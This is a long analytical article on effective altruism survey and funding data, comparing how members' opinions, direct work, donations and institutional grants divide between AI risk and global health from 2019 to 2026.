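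Most people who are earning to give don't make large gifts. In the 2020 survey, their median donation was $2,000, or 4.6% of income, and only about 30% gave a tenth or more of their income. Nearly two in five gave less than $1,000, and one in five gave $20,000 or more. Among those who had joined the movement between 2009 and 2014, the median was around $20,000, or about 20% of income.

Some of the others were probably saving to give later. In the 2017 survey, non-students earning to give who thought it best to "act now" had given a median of $4,510, compared with $712 for those who preferred to invest and act later. Others were still early in their careers. So the number of people earning to give is a poor guide to how much they donate in any one year.

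### A few donors decide the dollar totals

Rethink Priorities reports that the top 1.3% of donors gave $6.4 million in 2019, 60% of the total. That is about 26 people, because the analysis code takes 1.3% of the whole sample. Their $6.4 million was twice the total that all respondents assigned to the four main causes. Gifts of less than $2,500 made up under 5% of all the money given.

Donations were similarly concentrated in the previous year's survey, from 2019. Donors who gave more than $100,000 were 1.3% of donors and supplied 57% of the money. The 55% who gave $1,000 or less supplied 1.4%.

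With giving this uneven, one person can noticeably change a cause's share of the dollars. The published averages for 2020 show that this happened with AI. Across the 429 people who named a cause, the average gift to long-term and AI charities was $975, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the gifts were spread, was $9,964. From these two numbers we can work out a minimum for the largest gift, because it can't be smaller than the sum of the squared gifts divided by the sum of the gifts:

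(428 × 9,964² + 429 × 975²) ÷ 418,403 ≈ 102,500

So one person gave at least $102,500 to MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, about a quarter of all the donations the survey recorded for this category. Without that person, the category's share of the dollars assigned to the four main causes would fall from 13.5% to 10.5% or less, while its share of donors would hardly change.

A similar calculation shows that nobody in the data can have given more than about $450,000 to global poverty, and the limits for the other causes are lower. But gifts of more than $500,000 made up 36% of all the money that respondents reported, and at most seven people can have made them. Those people must either have divided their money among several causes or left at least part of it unassigned. Most of them probably left some unassigned, because their gifts add up to about $3.9 million, more than respondents assigned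 to all causes combined, including "other".

The dollar shares by cause therefore leave out much of the money from the largest donors, and adding even one of these donors could change the shares substantially. If one more person had reported giving $500,000 to AI charities, the AI share of the assigned dollars would have risen from 14% to 26%, and the global poverty share would have fallen from 55% to 47%. If that person had given to global poverty instead, its share would have risen to 61%. In both cases, the share of donors giving to each cause would have changed by less than half a percentage point.

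The Centre for Effective Altruism received more money than any other charity in the 2018 survey, although it was not among the four with the most donors. In the same survey, the Humane League, an animal charity, moved up sharply, mostly because of one large gift. British respondents were 11% of the 2020 sample but gave 41% of the money, and this lead disappeared when the analysts capped each person's gifts at $100,000.

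Averages from donation records can jump in the same way. Giving What We Can tracks gifts by people who completed a trial pledge, a temporary version of the 10% Pledge. The average was $1,413 for trial pledges that began in 2015, $4,967 for 2016 and $1,284 for 2017. A few large donors probably account for most of the jump.

The survey also covers only part of what members give. To estimate the rest, Rethink Priorities assumed that respondents who skipped the donation question gave half as much on average as those who answered it, which raises the $10.7 million to about $13.1 million. It then assumed that 30% of members had taken the survey, halfway between two earlier estimates of 20% and 40%, and estimated that members who aren't billionaires gave $43.6 million a year. Moss separately estimated $78 million, with a range of $41 million to $140 million. By either estimate, the gifts that respondents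 assigned to a cause were less than a tenth of what these members gave.

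## What share of members work on AI risk, and what share on global health?

About twice as many members work on AI risk as on global health, the reverse of the pattern in donations. In the 2024 EA Survey, 42% of respondents who worked for an effective altruism organisation or did direct work said their work involved AI risk, and 19% said it involved global health. These people could name several causes. David Moss of Rethink Priorities supplied the figures privately for a forum post of January 2026:

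| Cause | People | Share of those in such jobs (about 631) | Share of all respondents (2,078) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 266 | 42% | 13% |
| Movement building | 198 | 31% | 10% |
| Global health | 119 | 19% | 6% |
| Animal welfare | 115 | 18% | 6% |
| Biosecurity | 87 | 14% | 4% |
| Other | 74 | 12% | 4% |
| Other existential risks | 72 | 11% | 3% |
| Cause prioritisation | 49 | 8% | 2% |

Moss gave counts and percentages but not the size of the group they were based on. It must have been about 631 people, since 266 were 42.16% of it.

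### Why 42% is not the share of members who work on AI

The 42% who worked on AI risk are a share of the 631 people in the table, not of all effective altruists. Those people made up only 30% of the sample and were included because they already worked for one of the movement's organisations or did direct work. If nobody else in the sample worked on these causes, 13% of respondents worked on AI risk and 6% on global health.

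Those two figures may be slightly low. When the same survey asked about people's main way of doing good, 28.7% chose full-time work on an impactful cause and 8.6% chose part-time work on one, a total of 37%, compared with 30% in Moss's table. Some of the difference may be people who skipped the question about causes, or who work on a cause in a government or university and don't consider it direct work in the movement's sense. If all 37% were divided among the causes in the same proportions as the 631, about 16% of respondents worked on AI risk and 7% on global health.

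But highly engaged members, who are far more likely to have these jobs, make up more of the sample than of the community. Reweighting the sample to match the central 2019 estimate of the community lowers the AI risk figure from 13% to about 10%, and the global health figure from 6% to between 4% and 5%. This assumes that direct workers choose the same causes whatever their level of engagement. The AI risk figure might be lower still, since less engaged members tend to give AI risk lower priority. A reasonable estimate is therefore that between a tenth and a sixth of members work on AI risk, and 4% to 7% on global health.

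The 266 AI workers may not all work on AI risk full-time, because people could name several causes. Someone who runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, for example, might tick both AI risk and movement building. The 631 people gave 980 answers, 349 more than one each, so at most 349 of them named more than one cause and at least 282 named only one. Anywhere from none to all of the 266 AI workers could have named more than one.

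The same overlap makes it hard to say how many people work on global catastrophic risks of any kind. AI risk, biosecurity and other existential risks received 425 answers in total, but a person who works on all three is counted three times. The number of people is therefore between 266 and 425, or 42% to 67% of the group.

An earlier count suggests that the 2024 group was not unusually small. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, Moss mentioned an EA Survey sample, probably from the larger 2022 survey, with more than 500 people who worked for the movement's organisations and 800 who did direct work. Some people must have been in both groups. Scaled down to the size of the 2024 sample, the two groups combined would include about 470 to 760 people, depending on the overlap. The 2024 group, with 631 people, is well within that range.

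### Jobs and career plans in 2019

Rethink Charity, which ran the 2019 survey, asked all respondents, whatever their job, which cause they were currently researching, studying or working on, and which they would like a career in.

Improving rationality, decision-making and science was the most common answer for both current work and desired careers, and AI risk was second for both. Mental health and global poverty came next for current work, while global poverty was third for desired careers. Among people who had worked for one of the movement's organisations, the three most common areas of current work were meta, AI risk and animal welfare.

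The published summary lists AI risk, other existential risks and climate change as the causes members most wanted careers in, but the body of the report gives that ranking only for people with experience at the movement's organisations. The summary therefore overstates how much the whole sample leaned towards AI risk.

The question was also worded broadly enough to include a lot of ordinary work and study. A chemist could say she worked on improving science, and a psychologist could say he worked on mental health, even if effective altruism had nothing to do with their choice of job. This is probably why those two areas rank so much higher in these answers than in members' opinions about which causes deserve priority.

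At the time, 207 respondents worked for one of the movement's organisations, while another 607 had applied to one or planned to work for one but had never done so. Of the 1,756 people who answered a question about what kept them from getting more involved, 29% said there were too few jobs that suited them and 23% said the movement's jobs were too hard to get.

Respondents to the 2019 survey listed the fields in which they had at least three years of work or graduate study. Of the 1,206 people who named at least one field, 27% named software engineering and 8.5% machine learning, but only 13 people, about 1%, named technical AI safety. So most of the respondents who said they were working on AI risk had either started recently or were doing something other than technical research.

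### Todd's estimate of 430 people on AI and 133 on global poverty

An often-quoted estimate of the movement's labour comes from these 2019 answers. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, Benjamin Todd took the answers about current work from respondents at level 5, the top of the engagement scale, and calculated each cause's share. He then applied those shares to an estimate of the number of highly engaged people worldwide.

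| Cause | Share of answers at level 5 | Estimated people |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, cause prioritisation and rationality | 37% | 885 |
| AI risk | 18% | 430 |
| Other near-term work, such as mental health | 12% | 235 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 10% | 239 |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 221 |
| Global poverty | 6% | 133 |
| Biosecurity | 4% | 96 |
| Other | 4% | 88 |

Todd also guessed that 20 people worked on scientific research and 10 on American policy, which brings his total to 2,357.

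The percentages add up to about 100 because Todd "normalised" them, dividing the number of answers for each cause by the total number of answers. This turns a share of people into a share of answers. Suppose one person works only on AI risk, and another divides her time equally between AI risk, biosecurity and movement building. Both work on AI risk, so the share of people is 100%. But they gave four answers between them, two of which were AI risk, so the normalised share is 50%. AI risk takes up 67% of their combined working time, which neither figure measures.

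Normalising also lowers the 2024 figures considerably. In Moss's table, 42% of people named AI risk, which accounted for 27% of the answers, and 19% named global health, which accounted for 12%. The ratio of AI risk to global health is about 2.2 to 1 either way. Normalised figures can be used to compare causes, but they understate how many people do at least some work on each.

Todd first described his total of roughly 2,300 people as those at level 5, but in October 2021 he added a correction that it covered levels 4 and 5 together. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 1,140 people were at level 5 alone. With that total, Todd's percentages would give roughly 205 people working on AI risk and 68 on global poverty. His original figures of 430 and 133 still work as estimates for levels 4 and 5 combined if people at both levels work on the same mix of causes. Todd quickly checked the level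 4 answers and found them very similar to those at level 5.

A larger problem is that the method assigns every highly engaged person to a cause, including students and people with unrelated jobs. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 505 people in the whole community worked for aligned organisations in 2019. Others did direct work elsewhere, such as in universities, but probably not enough to bring the total to 2,300. The figures of 430 for AI risk and 133 for global poverty are therefore probably too high as counts of full-time workers.

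Readers of the Forum version, *How are resources in EA allocated across issues*, raised similar doubts about other rows. One pointed out that many people who listed movement building were volunteers organising local groups in their spare time, and guessed that the 885 people in the meta row did the work of about 450 full-time staff, or fewer. Another noted that the mental health figure probably included psychologists in ordinary practice. Among people employed by the movement's organisations, only about 5% of answers were for mental health and about 2% for climate change.

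The choice of level 5 also affects the result. The engagement scale ranks people with jobs inside the movement higher, and people in global health mostly work outside it, so global health will tend to have fewer people at that level.

Todd compared labour with money by valuing each person's work at $100,000 a year, which makes the work on AI risk worth $43 million a year and the work on global poverty $13 million. He warned that the $100,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten, and one commenter argued for a figure closer to $400,000. A different figure would change both amounts in the same proportion, so AI risk would still have about three times as much labour as global poverty. But Todd estimated that global health received 44% of the movement's funding in the same year, and AI risk 10%.

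The 2019 and 2024 surveys don't establish that either cause grew, because their figures cover different groups. AI risk made up 18% of answers in 2019 and 27% in 2024, while global health made up 6% and 12%. The 2019 figures cover everyone at level 5, including people whose answers described their studies or an unrelated job, but the 2024 figures cover only people who worked for the movement's organisations or did direct work. Leaving out the psychologists and general scientists would raise the share of every other cause even if nobody had changed jobs. In both surveys, AI risk had two to three times as many answers as global health.

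### What the other members do

Most members don't work directly on any of these causes. In 2024, 57% of respondents had full-time jobs, 12% were self-employed, 11% worked part-time and 23% were students, with some people in more than one group. Only 28.7% said that full-time work on an impactful cause was their main way of doing good, so about half or more of those with full-time jobs must have been working on something else.

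Donating was the main way of doing good for 26.5% of respondents, almost as many as chose full-time work. Another 26% said they were building skills to have an impact later, and 6.5% said they weren't currently spending much time or money on doing good.

A separate question asked respondents for their main career strategy. The results differed a good deal between highly engaged members and the rest:

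| Main career strategy, 2024 | All | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18.5% | 22.1% | 14% |
| Earning to give | 15% | 9.8% | 21.4% |
| Still deciding | 14% | – | – |
| Government and policy | About 10% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Not focusing career on impact for now | About 10% | 3.7% | 17.8% |
| Building organisations | About 9% | 11.2% | 6.9% |
| Entrepreneurship | About 7% | 8.8% | 4.7% |
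| Community building | About 6% | 7.2% | 4% |

Figures marked "about" are averages of the two groups, weighted by group size. A dash means the survey team didn't report the figure.

None of these strategies belongs to a single cause, so the 18.5% in research can't simply be added to the AI total.

The share of respondents earning to give rose from 10.2% in 2022 to 15% in 2024, while the share still deciding fell from 19.6% to 14%. This may be partly because respondents were older and further into their careers. Undergraduates made up 17.7% of the sample in 2020 but only 9.4% in 2024. In 2019, 38% of respondents chose earning to give, but that survey asked which career paths they planned to follow and let them choose as many as they liked. Of the 709 people who chose earning to give, 219 also planned to work for one of the movement's organisations.

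### Members as a share of each field

The equivalent of about 1,100 full-time employees worked on AI safety in 2025, according to a count published that September. About 600 were in technical research and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same author estimated the total for 2022 at about 400, with 300 of them in technical research.

The count comes from a list of 115 organisations, with staff numbers guessed from each one's website. It probably misses many people. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, is listed with 10 staff, but a researcher there put its technical safety staff at about 18. He also pointed out that many academics and Chinese research groups do safety work without using that label. The number of safety papers accepted each year at major AI conferences grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, which also suggests the field extends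 well beyond the listed organisations.

The list also overcounts in places. It includes the research group Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It also counts 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though someone who works there said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI.

If all 266 survey respondents who worked on AI risk did so full-time at the listed organisations, they would make up about a quarter of the 1,100. The number of members in the field is presumably larger, since many members don't take the survey. The 2019 survey reached roughly 40% of highly engaged members. If the 2024 survey reached 40% of members in these jobs, about 665 members worked on AI risk and about 300 on global health.

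The 665 members working on AI risk can't be treated as 60% of the 1,100 people in the AI safety workforce, because the two numbers count different groups. The 665 includes part-time workers, people who combine AI with other causes, and people who work for organisations that aren't on the list. It also depends on the 2024 response rate, which nobody has measured. If that rate was 60%, about 440 members work on AI risk.

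The count of 1,100 also includes many people with no obvious connection to effective altruism, such as staff of the European Union's AI Office and the British government's AI Security Institute. Some members argue, from personal impressions, that nearly everyone doing the best AI safety research shares the movement's values, even those who would never call themselves effective altruists. That may be true, but sharing the movement's values is a much looser test of membership than the one the survey uses.

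Members are a tiny fraction of the global health workforce on any plausible assumption. Even 300 members would be few compared with the millions of nurses, doctors and community health workers employed in poor countries, and the many other people who run programmes for aid agencies, charities and health ministries. David Manheim made this point in a comment on Todd's estimates, writing of a "huge non-EA workforce" that already does what members want done in global health.

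The gap between 266 and 119 therefore shows where members work, but it is a poor measure of how much work the movement pays for. The people who deliver donor-funded malaria nets are usually local health workers who may never have heard of effective altruism and would have no reason to take its survey. The same is true to some extent in animal welfare. Another commenter, who had worked with several of the large animal charities that Open Philanthropy funds, guessed that fewer than 10% of their employees engaged with any effective altruism material that wasn't about animals, and that far fewer filled in the EA Survey.

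## Where does the money given in effective altruism's name go?

In the memo for Giving What We Can, Moore estimates that organisations connected with effective altruism moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. Roughly 50% went to global health, 30% to global catastrophic risks, 10% to animal welfare, 5% to climate change and 5% to everything else. AI risk is part of the 30% and probably received 20% to 25% of all the money.

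"Money moved" means donations that an organisation raised or directed, whoever the donors were, so the $2 billion is not a total of members' own giving. Moore leaves out gifts to charities that no impact-focused evaluator recommends or funds. Founders Pledge, which raises money from entrepreneurs, moved about $300 million in 2025, but Moore counts only $180 million of it. Moore's split by cause is a rough estimate made with help from the AI model Claude.

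### Two organisations set the split

Moore gives separate percentages for Coefficient Giving, for GiveWell and for everyone else. Multiplying each group's total by its percentages gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Total | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate change | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 350 | 500 | 100 | – | 50 |
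| GiveWell | 490 | 490 | – | – | – | – |
| Everyone else | 490 | 196 | 98 | 49 | 98 | 49 |
| Together | 1,980 | 1,036 (52%) | 598 (30%) | 149 (8%) | 98 (5%) | 99 (5%) |

The sums closely match Moore's overall percentages, but they are less exact than they look because most of the inputs are rounded to the nearest five or ten percentage points.

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell moved three-quarters of the money. Coefficient Giving supplied 84% of the funding for catastrophic risks, and GiveWell supplied 47% of the funding for global health. Without Coefficient Giving, global health would have 70% of the remaining money and catastrophic risks 10%. Without GiveWell, catastrophic risks would be slightly ahead, with 40% to global health's 37%. The split between causes therefore depends heavily on whether one counts both organisations as part of the movement.

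Coefficient Giving also funds many grants that GiveWell recommends, so the same money could be counted twice. Moore confirmed in reply to a reader that GiveWell's $490 million excludes money from Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The remaining roughly $800 million came from the couple and equals about 40% of the total Moore counted.

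GiveWell's *February 2026 Updates* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for the twelve months to the end of January 2026, less than the $490 million in the table. Malaria was the largest area, followed by vaccination, malnutrition and safe water. The two totals can differ because Moore counts money when donors hand it over, while GiveWell counts it when it approves a grant.

### How much of the catastrophic-risk money is for AI?

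Most of Coefficient Giving's funding for AI and biosecurity in 2024 and 2025 went to AI. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its work on these risks puts its AI commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Biosecurity received $30 million and $65 million in those years.

The two figures for 2025 add up to $416 million, about $84 million less than the $500 million in the table. Rounding may explain part of the gap. The AI figure covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", so it may also leave out some policy work. AI therefore received at least 70% of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk money, and 87% if the whole gap was AI work.

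Less than half of the $351 million seems to have paid for technical research. According to the CEO's letter, technical AI safety received $157 million in 2025 through more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, is even more focused on AI. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations. About $29 million of that, or 86%, was for AI and $2.6 million was for biosecurity, judging by what the organisations had worked on in the previous two years. Some of them work on several causes, so the AI share could be from 82% to 89%.

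Other small funders are probably less focused on AI. For example, Sentinel Bio works on pandemics, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has a nuclear programme as well as an AI one. If between half and 86% of the smaller funders' $98 million went to AI, the whole movement put $400 million to $520 million into AI risk in 2025, or 20% to 26% of the total. Global health received 2 to 2.5 times as much.

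The true AI figure may be somewhat higher, because several funders didn't give Moore their numbers for 2025. Two of them, Macroscopic Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, together probably put around $40 million into AI safety. Moore also lists Longview at about $30 million, but Longview reports directing over $50 million. The difference may be gifts that Longview recommended but donors paid directly to charities. Adding all this money would raise AI's share by only two or three percentage points.

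In Moore's figures, the share of money going to catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, but the real increase was probably smaller. Coefficient Giving committed $198 million to AI and biosecurity in 2024, and Moore's percentages imply about $110 million from everyone else. Together, that is about $310 million, or 26% of the 2024 total of $1.2 billion. Funding for catastrophic risks still roughly doubled, to about $600 million in 2025, but its share rose only a few points because GiveWell's total more than doubled in the same year.

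### Changes since 2019

AI's share of the money has at least doubled since 2019, when Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated it at 10%. Global health's share has risen too.

| Cause | 2019 (Todd) | 2025 (from Moore and funders' figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | $185 million (44%) | $1,036 million (52%) |
| AI risk | $40 million (10%) | $400–520 million (20–26%) |
| Other catastrophic risks | $52 million (13%) | $80–200 million (4–10%) |
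| Animal welfare | $55 million (13%) | $149 million (8%) |
| Everything else | $84 million (20%) | $197 million (10%) |
| Total | $416 million | $1,980 million |

Without adjusting for inflation, spending on AI grew by a factor of ten to thirteen, and spending on global health by a factor of five to six. Both gained share because the "everything else" row shrank from a fifth of the money to a tenth. Part of that drop may come from a difference in categories. Todd listed American policy, scientific research and meta separately, but Moore has no rows for them and may count some of that work under the other causes.

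Todd's estimate is solid for the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but less reliable for other donors. He averaged three years of Open Philanthropy's grants from its public database, since many grants covered three years or more and a single year would have been misleading. The average was about $260 million a year. He then added to the global health total $80 million that other donors gave to GiveWell's recommended charities, $20 million that GiveWell thought it had influenced without recording, and a guess of $5 million for everyone else.

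For longtermist and meta causes, he added up the medium-sized donors he knew of, rounded up to $30 million, and divided the total among causes based on his impressions. Donors had given about $9 million to one animal welfare fund and $11.6 million to two comparable funds for longtermist and meta work, so he scaled the $30 million down by that ratio to estimate $23 million for animal welfare. An error of $10 million in the estimate for AI would change AI's share by only about two percentage points.

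The choice of which donors to count could matter far more. Todd left out those who don't explicitly give in the name of effective altruism, including the Gates Foundation, though he called this "a very vague boundary". Otherwise, he wrote, the total might have to include billions of dollars spent on highly cost-effective health programmes, pandemic prevention and climate change.

### A decline that disappeared

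Anyone who adds up the public grant databases will get a lower figure for AI and may conclude that the movement's funding is falling, as Rubens (2025) did at first in *Historical EA funding data*.

Rubens combined the published grants of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and added summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators. He removed Open Philanthropy grants that also appeared in GiveWell's list and converted all amounts to 2025 dollars. The 2025 data were incomplete, so he scaled them up. For example, GiveWell's list looked complete through June, so he doubled its total for that half of the year.

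The totals seemed to fall steadily after 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost one of its main backers, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Money appeared to be shifting from global health to AI and other longtermist causes.

Readers soon found large gaps. GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, $155 million more than Rubens had estimated, and eventually granted $418 million, more than twice his estimate. Open Philanthropy's database was missing perhaps half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, because Open Philanthropy hadn't yet published some grants and would never publish others. The sources also omitted Founders Pledge and Longview. Moore and a colleague, who had counted those two and many smaller organisations, had already found that funding rose between 2023 and 2024.

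Rubens added the missing amounts and withdrew the claim of a general decline. But he had figures on unpublished grants only for 2024 and 2025, so his new totals for those years can't be compared with his totals for earlier years. Moore's figures suggest that Coefficient Giving moved about $650 million a year from 2022 to 2024 and then about $1 billion in 2025.

Even the original data only weakly supported the claim that money had moved from global health to AI. One reader calculated that between 2022 and 2024 grants fell by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist causes and 23% for animal welfare. Another replied that global health had still lost the most in dollars. Rubens looked quickly at Open Philanthropy's published longtermist grants and found that funding had risen for AI and stayed about the same for other risks. He took this to mean that any money moved to AI came from outside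 the longtermist causes.

*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) is a maintained successor to Rubens's spreadsheet. A script updates it from what funders publish, so it can't include grants that funders keep private. If those grants are still mostly for catastrophic risks, AI's share of its totals will be too low.

### How much of this is members' money?

In 2019, gifts from members who weren't billionaires were probably between a tenth and a fifth of the total. Rethink Priorities' guess of $43.6 million a year is 10% of Todd's $416 million total, and Moss's alternative of $78 million is 19%. The top of Moss's range, $140 million, is a third. These comparisons are loose because members also give to charities that Todd didn't count.

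Records from Giving What We Can suggest that $43.6 million is too low a guess for the whole community. Rethink Priorities noted that Giving What We Can's website showed its members had given $126.8 million in total by December 2019 and $203.4 million by December 2020. That implies $77 million in one year from roughly 5,000 people. However, the website may have been out of date in December 2019, as an earlier total had stayed exactly the same from December 2017 to December 2018. Not all pledgers consider themselves members of the community, and one very rich pledger could account for much of the sum. The totals aren't divided by cause, so they can't show whether pledgers favour global health.

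By 2025 members' share had probably fallen, because large funders grew much faster than the community did. If the roughly 10,000 people the Centre for Effective Altruism classes as actively involved each gave about $7,500, the average in the 2020 survey, they would have given $75 million, less than 4% of the money Moore counted. Even if the average were twice as high today, the conclusion would be the same.

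Most of the individual donors aren't active members either. Moore estimates that about 86,000 people gave through the movement's organisations in 2025, up from 69,000 the year before. This double-counts anyone who gave through two organisations, but the 10,000 active members would still be a small minority even if all of them had donated. More than 30,000 people gave through GiveWell, which, as Todd observed, attracts many donors who won't fund causes other than GiveWell's.

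GiveWell's $490 million and Coefficient Giving's $500 million for catastrophic risks are poor evidence of whether members prefer global health or AI, because large institutions directed both sums and the money came mostly from other people.

### Records of smaller donors

Excluding both institutions gives a somewhat closer picture of ordinary members' giving. Of the remaining $490 million, about 40% went to global health, 20% to catastrophic risks, 20% to climate change and 10% to animal welfare. But Founders Pledge, whose donors are entrepreneurs, many of them wealthy, moved more than a third of this money. The $490 million also includes money from professional grantmakers such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Climate change's share is so large partly because Giving Green, a climate charity evaluator, received about $50 million from one anonymous donor and counted about $30 million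 as money moved in 2025.

National fundraising organisations, which collect donations from the public in one country or region, are a better guide to smaller donors. Together they raised about $64 million in 2025, up from $44 million. More than half came through Effektiv Spenden, which serves Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Its Dutch counterpart raised over $5 million, and those in Australia, Norway, Canada, Spain, Sweden and New Zealand raised over $1 million each. Moore doesn't divide these totals by cause. Many of these organisations pass money on to GiveWell, as one of Rubens's readers pointed out, so global health probably receives a large part of what they raise.

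EA Funds lets donors choose between four funds, for animal welfare, global health, the long-term future and the movement's own infrastructure. Its *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025. Counting grants wouldn't show which cause donors prefer, because the long-term fund has specialised in small grants to individuals. According to Todd, by early 2020 the animal fund had received about $9 million and the long-term and infrastructure funds together $11.6 million. Even complete totals would understate support for global health, since a donor who wants to fund malaria nets can give to GiveWell instead.

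Global health also has more donors. About 2,000 people have given through Longview's public fund for catastrophic risks, compared with more than 30,000 GiveWell donors in a single year. The real ratio is lower than fifteen to one, because donors worried about AI can also give elsewhere, such as to the Long-Term Future Fund or directly to a research group. Global health still has more donors, which is consistent with the ratio of more than three to one in the 2020 survey.

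### The split in 2026

AI's share will almost certainly be higher in 2026. By the autumn, Coefficient Giving was on course to commit over $1 billion to AI that year, nearly three times the 2025 figure, although its chief executive had warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically. In August alone it committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Biosecurity had received more than $150 million.

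Funding for global health is growing quickly as well. In February, GiveWell planned to grant at least $500 million in 2026. By July it had committed over $400 million and expected the year's total to approach or exceed $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The commitment in the title came from Coefficient Giving, which had earlier set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. With more money to spend, GiveWell has lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness it requires of programmes from eight times its benchmark to six times. It expects this change to add about $90 million in grants.

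If both forecasts hold, Coefficient Giving's AI grants will roughly equal all of GiveWell's grants. Global health would probably still have somewhat more money overall, because other funders support it too, but its lead would be far smaller than in 2025. We can't add the two organisations' totals, because part of GiveWell's $1 billion comes from Coefficient Giving. Commitments also exceed current spending, because some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years, and its grant of more than $70 million to the safety lab Redwood Research covers two.

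### New donors from AI companies

People who have grown rich from AI could soon give far more than the whole movement does now. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money. At the closing price on 23 November, they were worth roughly:

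| Source | Value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| The company's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's match | $70 billion | For most employees, spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Up to a year after the sale |

The company adds one or three shares for each share an employee pledges, depending on how long the employee has worked there, and about half of the staff take part. If the pledges and the match paid out 5% a year, they would supply $3.5 billion a year, more than the $2 billion that Moore counted for 2025.

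All of these values depend on the share price, which moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. The founders' promises aren't legally binding, and the company's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year.

Some of these people have close ties to effective altruism. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* listed several. Chief executive Dario Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark and employee Amanda Askell have taken the 10% Pledge. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote in 2019 that he identified as an effective altruist. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The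 Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than from the other leading AI companies combined but a small fraction of Anthropic's staff, which reached 5,300 by November.

The donors have been vague about which causes they will support, and much of what they have said suggests priorities other than the movement's. The founders haven't decided on recipients. In January, Fortune (2026) linked their pledge to Amodei's concern about inequality caused by AI. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's fund might make "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations", and gives job losses from AI as an example of a problem it could address. The company's other commitments include $200 million for work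 on AI and the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of these is mainly for global health or for preventing catastrophic harm from AI.

Employees may choose differently. Moore reports that some of the newly wealthy have given to GiveWell for years, while others are working with Coefficient Giving and similar organisations on donations for animal welfare, biosecurity and AI risk. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects groups that test AI systems or research how to make them safe to benefit most, and groups that want to halt AI development to get little. But some of the most likely recipients won't take the money, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and refuses donations from AI companies and their executives to protect its independence.

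Charities in other causes are preparing too. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that GiveDirectly has arranged a larger supply of the mobile phones that poor households need to receive its cash transfers. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, who has met a couple of Anthropic employees, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* (Woo) describes charities courting AI workers for causes most philanthropists overlook. These are the hopes of people seeking donations, and they don't show what share of employees will fund each cause.

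A fairly small number of decisions could therefore overturn the 2025 split. If the employees gave a tenth of their $70 billion to AI safety or GiveWell, that $7 billion would be at least thirteen times what the movement spent on AI risk in 2025 and fourteen times what GiveWell raised.

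## Why do members' opinions, jobs and money point in different directions?

Members rate AI risk and global health about equally, but more of them work on AI risk and more of the money goes to global health.

| Measure | AI risk | Global health | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion: respondents who rated it a top or near-top priority, 2024 | About 70% | About 70% | Neither |
| Direct work: share of people in such jobs, 2024 | 42% | 19% | AI risk |
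| Surveyed gifts: share of donors who named a cause, 2019 | 18% | 62% | Global health |
| Total funding: share of money moved, 2025 | 20–26% | 52% | Global health |

Timing explains part of the mismatch between opinions and gifts. In 2019, the last year with survey data on gifts, members still rated global poverty above AI risk. But global poverty had 3.4 times as many donors as AI risk, while only 1.3 to 1.4 times as many people rated it a top or near-top priority.

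### Large donors and GiveWell's donors

A few very rich people supply much of the money, so total spending doesn't have to match what most members want. As one Forum commenter pointed out, comparing the movement's funding with its surveys largely means comparing Moskovitz and Tuna's preferences with everyone else's.

This explains why spending can differ from opinion, but not why more of the money goes to global health. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave more to work on catastrophic risks than to global health, so global health's lead would have been larger without Coefficient Giving's grants.

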